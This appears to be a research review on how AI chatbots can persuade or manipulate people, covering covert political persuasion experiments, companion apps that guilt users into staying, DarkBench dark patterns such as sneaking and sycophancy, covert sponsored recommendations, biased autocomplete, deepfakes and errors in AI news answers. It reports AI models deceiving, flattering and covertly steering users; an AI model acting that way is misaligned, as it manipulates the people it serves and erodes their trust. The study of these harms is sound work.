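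The $100 figure for conventional advertising rests on the very cautious assumption that only 1% of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the researchers asked, and the median was 14%. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. At 14%, conventional advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, which would make the chatbots several times more expensive. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were only about as persuasive as the advertisements.

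The recruitment figures are more useful. Very few people seem to want to argue with a political chatbot, even for money. The Meta advertisement that offered no payment led to just 55 conversations. A second one offered $1 to anyone who talked to the chatbot and reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 sent it more than one message.

A company whose chatbot already has users can try to persuade them without advertising for an audience. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed, but a company could tell its chatbot to be more subtle. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of subtler persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

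Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, and paid registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had no such instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, some of the people who had used a normal version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

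The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

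The main obstacle was that people rarely talked about anything relevant. After five weeks, only a third of those with the secretly persuasive version had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Low exposure explains only part of the result. Even if the whole effect came from that 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for each of them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A few passing remarks seem much less persuasive than a real discussion.

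Hidden persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media and secretly told some of the chatbots to present it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The risk may therefore be greatest when users raise a political question themselves, for example by asking a chatbot which candidate would be better for their family, which the basic income experiment could not measure. Even a shift of 1 point might decide a close election if the company's chatbot was popular enough.

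### Can true facts manipulate?

Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort factual material, draws on research into paltering and on work showing that the order and emphasis of facts can change how people judge them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Around nine in ten of the theories were false. When the chatbot argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points. About 6% of the chatbot's claims were false even under this instruction, so these may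 account for some of the 4.6-point rise.

Truthfulness made a big difference here, whereas the British experiments suggested that false claims added little. The difference in topics probably explains this. Many true facts support each side of an argument about taxes or immigration, but few support the idea that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails. A rule against false claims therefore protects people best where the truth is fairly settled and does much less in ordinary politics, where most campaigning happens. Developers can also have their models refuse such requests. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always declined to promote the conspiracy theories, but refusing to argue about the minimum wage would be much harder to justify.

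Suppose three of ten sound studies find that rent control helps tenants, and the other seven find that it doesn't. A chatbot describes the three accurately but doesn't mention the rest. Has it manipulated the user?

One view is that a chatbot that persuades by selecting true facts hasn't manipulated the user, because it has given them real evidence and left them free to look for more. Lawyers, charities and candidates all choose the facts that suit them, and people expect opponents to supply the rest. If selecting facts were enough to count as manipulation, almost every election leaflet would be manipulative. Chen, Kalla and Le call persuasion "a legitimate and central feature of democratic discourse". One of the referees for Lin and colleagues wondered whether readers might find the results mildly reassuring, since the chatbots were polite and fairly accurate compared with cable news and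 social media.

The other answer, which builds on Noggle's point about selection, is that the chatbot has manipulated the user by controlling which evidence they reason from. A user who takes the three studies as typical will conclude that rent control usually works, even if they reason carefully. Being free to check the claims doesn't help much when a chatbot makes 25 of them in nine minutes. A private conversation with a chatbot also lacks the opponent who would bring up the other seven studies in a public debate.

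Whether a selection of true facts misleads users depends largely on what they believe about it. A user who knows that the chatbot will mention only favourable studies learns that at least three exist and can ask about the rest, but one who expects a fair summary is misled. Selecting true facts is therefore most clearly manipulative when the persuader relies on being mistaken for an impartial source. By this standard, a chatbot that a tenants' union runs under its own name is an ordinary advocate, but a general assistant secretly instructed to favour rent control manipulates its users even if everything it tells them is true.

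*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice telling people that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. As the title indicates, the notice made people harder to persuade, which suggests that some had assumed the chatbot was balanced.

But suspicion can also lead people to reject good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers used ChatGPT to try to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy, and instructed it to be truthful. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first told participants that it was biased towards the other political party.

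Knowing about the persuasion doesn't make people immune to it. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and many still changed their views. Perhaps they heard good arguments, or perhaps they didn't account enough for what the chatbot had left out. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

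A content rule against misleading selection of facts would also be hard to apply. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to talk people into wrong answers, and judges labelled the tactics they used. The judges agreed least about which statements were true but misleading. Persuaders relied on such statements alone in only 1.4% of conversations, but they were free to lie. A rule that banned only lies would give them a reason to switch to the tactic judges find hardest to recognise.

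## Can product design and advertising steer users without their noticing?

A chatbot can influence people without arguing for anything. It can keep them talking when they want to leave, recommend products a company has paid to promote, or complete their sentences with opinions they didn't already hold.

### Holding on to users who say goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they usually earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. Across three collections of chatbot data, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

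The researchers audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and judged a reply manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The average was 37% without Flourish and 31% with it.

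These figures don't show that the companies designed the replies. Users create the characters on Character.ai, for instance, and some may deliberately write a possessive boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish behaved differently because of its purpose, which is plausible, but one app is a small basis for comparison.

The researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied the companion's reply to the goodbye and measured how long people stayed afterwards.

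| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds |

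The last reply worked by making people curious. In a second experiment, it was just as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship. People didn't report expecting more enjoyment from staying. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment, and in three-quarters of them the user had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, and some even reassured the chatbot.

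An extra 80 seconds is not much time, and this was a single conversation with a stranger. But companies have little commercial reason to give up the curiosity hook. In another experiment, people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. Begging and pretending to restrain the user did drive people away.

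Anthropic and OpenAI ban manipulation, and their bans could apply to companion apps that run on their models and make users feel guilty for leaving. The bans could not apply to a company that runs its own model. A rule against "one more thing" teasers would also be awkward, because a chatbot sometimes has something useful to add. OpenAI reduced similar teasers in ChatGPT in March 2026 by changing the model's behaviour.

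### Dark patterns in general-purpose chatbots

A dark pattern is an interface design, such as a hard-to-find cancel button, that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for equivalents in chatbots' replies. They wrote 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of behaviour, tried them on 14 models and used three of those models to judge all the replies. The percentages below are averages across the 14 models.

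- **Sneaking (79%):** changing the user's meaning when asked to summarise or rephrase a text.
- **User retention (77%):** fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is.
- **Harmful generation (55%):** producing misinformation, criminal advice or other harmful material.
- **Anthropomorphisation (35%):** claiming or implying that the chatbot is a person.
- **Brand bias (29%):** favouring the developer's own products.
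- **Sycophancy (13%):** reinforcing the user's views dishonestly.

The overall rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These rates were recorded under provocation, so they don't measure how often ordinary users met such behaviour. The researchers also couldn't test the hidden instructions that companies add to their finished products. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

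The categories also differ in how well content rules cover them. Usage policies already forbid much of what Kran and colleagues call harmful generation, but a user breaks no rule by asking for a summary, even if the model returns a distorted one. Brand bias is closer to advertising, although no outside company pays for it. GPT-4 showed it in 64% of tests and Mistral 7B in 1%.

### Paid recommendations inside the answer

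In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot promotes products for money. They asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot powered by one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

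Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The accuracy column shows how often they were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
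| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22% of the people whose chatbot openly tried to persuade them noticed any bias. The labels had no statistically significant effect on their choices. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't become more wary of the chatbot's advice.

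The chatbots wrote much longer descriptions of sponsored books, matched them to the reader's tastes and attached warnings to the alternatives. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the others, though this is a correlation. Because the chatbots rarely invented facts, a rule against false claims would miss most of this persuasion, as in the political experiments.

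More than 60% of participants in every group accepted a dollar in place of the book they had picked, so the choice of book may not have mattered much to them. People might be harder to steer when they are buying a car or choosing a mortgage. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The chatbots interfered with people's reasoning, which is a process harm, but the experiment gives little evidence of an outcome harm.

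An experiment with flights by Wu and colleagues shows the cost to users more clearly. They gave 23 models instructions that gently favoured a sponsored airline, and most recommended its flight even though it cost about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examined this work and found, in new experiments, a simple defence, which is to ask the chatbot for a comparison table. The most effective request made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on average across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. But users who don't suspect a sales pitch have less reason to ask for a table.

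An earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), also found that people overlook labels. Researchers put advertisements in a chatbot's replies. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. About half of those shown a "sponsored" icon said they hadn't noticed it.

OpenAI's behaviour specification seems to forbid this kind of hidden promotion. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version barred developers from presenting a chatbot as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A year later, GPT-5.2 still followed the instruction to promote books covertly. Anthropic's ban on deceptive techniques would probably apply to a shop that used Claude this way, but Claude followed the instruction too. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models.

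### How advertising in AI assistants works

The advertisements that companies sell are more cautious than those in the experiments. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. By October it had extended them to more than 80 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

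OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes advertisements that appear in a labelled box below the answer. A system separate from the chat model chooses them using the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, past chats and memories. It ranks candidates by relevance and by how much advertisers bid. Advertisers can't see the conversation or change the answer, and ChatGPT can't see the advertisement unless the user shares it. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

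*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the ad system uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of conversation. An ad can therefore closely match a user's concerns even if ChatGPT's answer stays independent of advertising. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) keep ads out of conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, or that concern political persuasion. They also forbid ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice.

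Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared companies' official descriptions of their products as of May 2026. Microsoft placed advertisements below Copilot's answers and added a sentence explaining how each one related to the conversation. Google could place them above, below or, in some markets, inside the AI summaries on its search page. Meta used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements elsewhere on its platforms, but disclosed no paid placement in the chats. Perplexity offered shopping but said that advertisers couldn't pay to appear among its related products. Anthropic promised that Claude would have no advertisements and that advertisers wouldn't influence its answers.

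Qiu and Mei found no company that publicly described selling places within the generated text. But because they relied on company documents, they could not rule out undisclosed influence. They define commercial influence as the change it makes to the probability that the assistant recommends a product:

influence = probability with the commercial intervention − probability without it

For example, suppose an assistant would normally recommend a hotel in 20% of similar conversations, but does so in 35% after a payment. The payment's influence is 15 percentage points. OpenAI could measure this by running ChatGPT with and without the advertising system, but a user sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Salvi and colleagues also warn that outsiders can't easily audit such systems without access to their instructions and records.

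Commercial interests can influence an AI assistant's answer even when it contains no advertisements. Sellers can rewrite product descriptions to make assistants more likely to recommend their products, a practice related to search engine optimisation. Nobody pays the assistant's provider for this, so there is no sponsorship to label. Qiu and Mei are more concerned about influence over which options an assistant compares, what actions it suggests and what users come to prefer over time. Such influence might never involve naming a product, and most proposals for labelling advertisements don't address it.

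### The case for advertising

OpenAI argues in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertising lets more people use powerful AI for free or with fewer limits. People who don't want advertisements can buy a more expensive subscription or accept fewer messages and features on the free plan. OpenAI also argues that useful advertisements help people find products and help small businesses compete. Television, newspapers and search engines have long used advertising to provide free or cheaper access, and a labelled advertisement for meal kits below a recipe gives little cause for concern.

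The book experiment gives this argument some support. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, people chose the sponsored ones only slightly more often than on the search page, and the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the sales pitch out of the chatbot's advice seems to protect people much better than labelling one that is already there. The comparison with ChatGPT isn't exact, since its ads are labelled and appear outside the answer.

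In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that its trial had not affected measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers less than two months in one country, and the announcement does not explain the measures. Measures of trust would also miss any influence that people didn't notice, because it wouldn't lower their trust.

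According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, or at most about a dollar per user per year. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites internal projections that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026. Advertising would have to grow a great deal to pay for free access, which gives OpenAI a reason to test the limits it has set itself. In 2024, Altman called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling".

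Commercial pressure can favour good answers as well as bad ones. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, notes that the abilities that make an assistant useful can also make its advertising more valuable. A company that makes its answers worse may lose the users its advertisers want to reach. This risk is a weaker safeguard when the change is too subtle for users to notice. OpenAI has promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but longer use gives the company more chances to show advertisements.

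### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Writing assistants can influence people through the words they suggest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants were twice as likely as people without the assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's view (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Their answers to a later survey also moved towards that view.

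*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this to other topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. This happened even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Most did not realise the suggestions were biased.

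Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI writing suggestions changed people's opinions more than giving them a ready-made argument did. The researchers attribute this to people partly persuading themselves as they write the biased view in their own words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this might happen. A suggestion draws the writer's attention to one aspect of a subject, and the writer then adds personal experience and reasons that fit it. Someone writing about school tests who sees "tests are unfair to" may start looking for examples of unfairness and never consider the other side. Its researchers caution that their work doesn't establish cause.

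Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but participants' opinions still shifted. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that emphasising an AI system's risk of error made people less likely to follow its wrong advice in simulated medical decisions. The difference may be that people can check a medical recommendation against the case in front of them, but have no similar way to check an autocomplete suggestion about the death penalty. They may also find it harder to distrust an argument they have just written.

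These experiments show what a deliberately biased assistant can do, but not whether the suggestions in Gmail or Google Docs lean the same way, or how long the changes last. Even a small bias could matter if millions of people use the same assistant, though different users might encounter different biases that partly cancel out.

The Model Spec's rule against steering users by leaving things out seems to cover slanted suggestions from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's ban on manipulative techniques might apply to a business that deliberately biased a writing tool built on Claude. Bias from the training data is harder to address because no customer chose it.

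## Does AI-made content that breaks no rule erode public trust?

A flattering chatbot or a slanted writing assistant affects the person who uses it. AI-made content can also affect people who have never used a chatbot, because they come across it in news feeds, search results and campaign material. If there is enough of it, people may stop trusting what they see and read, even if every item follows the rules.

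Trust can mean at least three things. People may trust a particular item, such as a video of a minister taking a bribe. They may trust an institution, such as a newspaper or a national statistics office. They may also trust an AI product to give correct answers. These kinds of trust can change independently. For example, someone who starts to doubt videos on social media might rely more on a familiar broadcaster as a result.

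### How fakes weaken genuine evidence

If 1% of the clips circulating online are undetectable fakes, a viewer who knows this and nothing else about a clip should be 99% confident that it is genuine. If fakes rise to 20%, the viewer should be only 80% confident, even though the clip has not changed and nobody has lied about it. Many of the fakes could be jokes or film scenes that the rules allow, which people have copied and shared without the original explanation.

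*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the calculation to clips that carry a digital signature, which shows where they came from, and to software that tries to detect fakes. The probability that an unsigned clip is genuine, if it passes the detector, is:

(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of clips that are fake, c is the share of genuine clips that carry a signature, f is the share of genuine clips the detector wrongly flags, and s is the share of fakes it catches. With no signatures and no detector, the formula reduces to 1 − π, which gives the 99% and 80% above. The table applies the formula to invented cases, assuming nobody can sign a fake.

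| Share of clips that are fake | Detector | Genuine clips with a signature | Confidence in an unsigned clip that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 99% |
| 20% | None | None | 80% |
| 20% | Catches 90% of fakes, wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips | None | 97% |
| 20% | None | 50% | 67% |
| 20% | None | 90% | 29% |

A good detector would restore most of the lost confidence. Signatures protect the clips that have them but make people more suspicious of the rest, so people would be less likely to believe a video from a witness whose old phone can't sign it.

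In practice, viewers usually know more than this. They may know who posted a clip or have seen the same event filmed from another angle. They also have to guess how common fakes are. A viewer who wrongly believes that half of all clips are fake will be only 50% confident in a genuine one, so alarming news coverage could reduce trust even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

### Crying fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains that in their theory, false denials become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes (fabricated or altered recordings and images) are. The liar doesn't need to use an AI product, so no provider's content rules can prevent the lie.

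The effect can be large. Suppose politicians deny every fake clip of themselves but only half of the genuine ones. If 1% of clips are fake, a viewer who hears a denial should still be 98% confident that the clip is genuine. If 20% are fake, confidence should fall to 67%.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories false. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults a real story about an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false and misleading. One version emphasised how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

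Two of the experiments compared written reports of the scandals with videos. When participants read a report, both responses increased support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. When participants watched a video, the response about uncertainty did not increase support, and blaming opponents did so in only one of the two experiments.

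Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of fakery to reduce trust in the media, but they generally found no such effect. The claims didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal either, so some participants may have supported the politician without accepting the denial. Fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain in support.

Calling a story fake helped a politician more than apologising or staying silent, but the study showed only that it was at least as effective as a simple denial. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the denial itself, which politicians could make long before deepfakes existed. In 2017, for instance, an American mayor called recordings of his derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real.

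The experiments ended the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had seen a convincing AI-made video, so the finding that video is hard to deny is the one most likely to be out of date.

A case from Sudan suggests that denial can create doubt without convincing many people. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a damaging recording by saying that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared public reactions to his statement with reactions to a post containing a real deepfake. People trusted Ardol's statement less than the deepfake post and were more uncertain about it, and it seems to have deceived fewer of them.

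A liar may need only to create uncertainty. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how a military commander on trial for war crimes might claim that a recording of an unlawful order used a cloned voice. The claim could help the commander even if the judges eventually rejected it, presumably because the prosecution would have to spend time and money answering it. Doubt can also have serious consequences outside court. Schiff and colleagues cite Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

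### Undisclosed images, cheap articles and the work of checking

A political campaign can use AI images without impersonating anyone or inventing an event. Suppose a party illustrates its housing plan with a picture of a pleasant street and doesn't say that AI made it. A voter who later learns that the street doesn't exist may start to doubt the party's real photographs too.

However, the public may not have much trust to lose. About half of Americans think campaign messages are rarely or never based on facts, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC, 2026).

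Mass-produced articles could reduce trust even if readers never learn that a machine wrote them, because readers may notice that more of what they find is vague or repetitive.

But the effect on trust could go either way. A reader who is tired of bad travel guides might distrust everything online, or might return to a publisher they know. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) expects people to rely more on authenticated sources for important information, which could benefit established news organisations. For both political images and cheap articles, the case that they erode trust rests mostly on reasoning about what might happen, with little experimental evidence.

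Marchal and colleagues also warned about the extra work of checking, which is easier to demonstrate. If an editor uses ten eyewitness clips without checking them, and 1% of clips are fake, the chance of using at least one fake is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If 20% are fake, the chance is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An editor in a hurry might accept a 10% risk but could hardly accept 89%, so somebody has to check every clip, including the genuine ones.

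Ferrara calls this extra burden an "epistemic tax", meaning a tax on finding out what is true. One of his examples is the AI-made expense receipt. Companies used to need only a glance at the logo and the total, but now they use software to examine the file and compare the claim with other records. The checks are meant to catch fraud, but honest employees have to go through them too.

### AI assistants that misreport the news

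People also encounter errors when they ask an AI assistant about the news, and usually neither the question nor the wrong answer breaks a content rule. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

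The Pew Research Center found some kind of problem in 81% of about 3,000 answers and at least one significant issue in 45%. The EBU (2025) reported serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

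The reviewers had a stake in the findings, because broadcasters depend on credit for their reporting and were pressing regulators to act. But invented details and outdated facts are errors by anyone's standards. The EBU and BBC found some improvement since a BBC study published in February 2025, and developers have replaced their models since then. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German international broadcaster DW, said the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared in 2026.

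A smaller test in August 2026 was more encouraging. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

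The chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). We can't tell from this test whether errors in ordinary news answers have become less common, because rejecting a false claim is a different task from summarising the day's events accurately.

Errors can reduce trust only if people notice them. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites a 2026 international survey in which, among people who used chatbots for news, only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources. Many errors will therefore mislead users without reducing their trust. A user who does discover a mistake might blame the chatbot or the broadcaster it misquoted.

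### What the surveys found

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The pollster YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a collection of research notes. The samples matched each population on traits such as age and education but weren't random, so the researchers disregard differences of two percentage points or less.

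*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions. But people who distrust chatbots are less likely to use them, so these figures don't describe the whole public. Only 21% said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% cited faster or easier answers. The survey cited by The Decoder found much lower trust among people who got news from chatbots, at 44%. The surveys covered different sets of countries and may have used different wording, so it's hard to say how much users trust AI news.

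People were much less keen on journalists using AI to produce the news. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 19% if humans provided some oversight, while 67% were comfortable with news made by humans (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). These attitudes have changed little since 2024, even though the share of people using AI for information in a given week has risen from 11% to 38%.

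People's views also depended on who was using AI. They were optimistic about its use by scientists and in healthcare, but pessimistic about its use by politicians, governments, social media companies and news organisations. According to fg-zettelkasten's summary of the findings, they were pessimistic because they believed these groups were dishonest. Distrust of institutions may therefore cause some of the distrust of AI, whereas the usual worry is that AI erodes trust in institutions.

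*State of the Facts 2026* (Torres, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,036 American adults, conducted between 29 July and 10 August 2026 with a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Trust in federal government information was lower than in 2024 on several subjects. The share of adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government information about health care fell from 26% to 16%, and the share for jobs and unemployment fell from 25% to 15%.

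Trust moved in opposite directions among supporters of the two main parties, so two years of AI-made content may not explain these declines. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies.

| Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 26% | 49% |
| Democrats | 72% | 41% |

The margin of error is larger for each party than for the whole sample, but changes of 23 and 31 points are much too big to be due to chance. The obvious explanation is that a Republican administration replaced a Democratic one in January 2025. AI-made content reached supporters of both parties, so it can't by itself explain why Republicans became more trusting.

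AI could still have reduced everyone's trust a little while the change of government had a much larger effect, but the figures can't show whether AI did. Averaging the two changes leaves a fall of four points, but that isn't a measure of AI's effect, because a new president may not please one party exactly as much as he upsets the other.

In the same survey, only 20% of Americans said it was easy to verify AI-generated information. 49% had little or no confidence that such information was reliable, though confidence had improved somewhat since 2024. Just 37% said it was easy to know whether information in general was true, but that share had barely changed in two years, while daily use of chatbots had nearly doubled. If AI were quickly making the truth harder to find, that share should have fallen by now.

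### Is shared truth at risk?

Ferrara makes a much stronger claim than these surveys support. He argues that AI can produce a whole setting that makes a false belief seem normal, including documents, witnesses and conversations. Many institutions rely on evidence that used to be hard to forge, such as a customer's voice at a bank or a video in court. Once forgery is easy, Ferrara says, societies may reasonably decide to discount digital evidence altogether. Establishing the truth would then be slow and expensive, and liars could more easily escape blame.

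The clip calculation gives the claim a sound basis, since it shows that honest material can lose credibility. But Ferrara supports the claim with selected cases rather than measurements of trust. They include a fake video meeting that led an employee in Hong Kong to transfer money to criminals, and automated phone calls that imitated a politician's voice to discourage people from voting. These cases are serious, but they involve fraud or impersonation that content rules already forbid, so they provide little evidence of how much damage permitted content does.

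The researchers Felix Simon (a co-author of the Reuters Institute's report), Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier doubt that cheap production changes much, arguing that demand and attention limit the harm. The web already contained far more false and low-quality material than anyone could read. If someone reads 20 articles a day, mostly from outlets they know, another million bad articles won't necessarily change which 20 they read.

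Older research on false news supports this view. Schiff and colleagues describe evidence that false stories make up a small part of most people's news and that individual stories may not be very persuasive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2017 study that found exposure was concentrated among people already persuaded.

The argument from demand is weaker when people see AI-made material they didn't ask for. Someone who doesn't want machine-written news can still read a wrong summary at the top of a search page. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 57% of people had seen AI-generated answers or summaries during the previous week, often because a search engine displayed them.

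The liar's dividend persists even if demand for fakes is limited. A politician who calls a real recording fake only needs voters to believe that deepfakes are common, even if they have never seen one. Fakes that persuade almost nobody can still give people an excuse to disbelieve genuine evidence.

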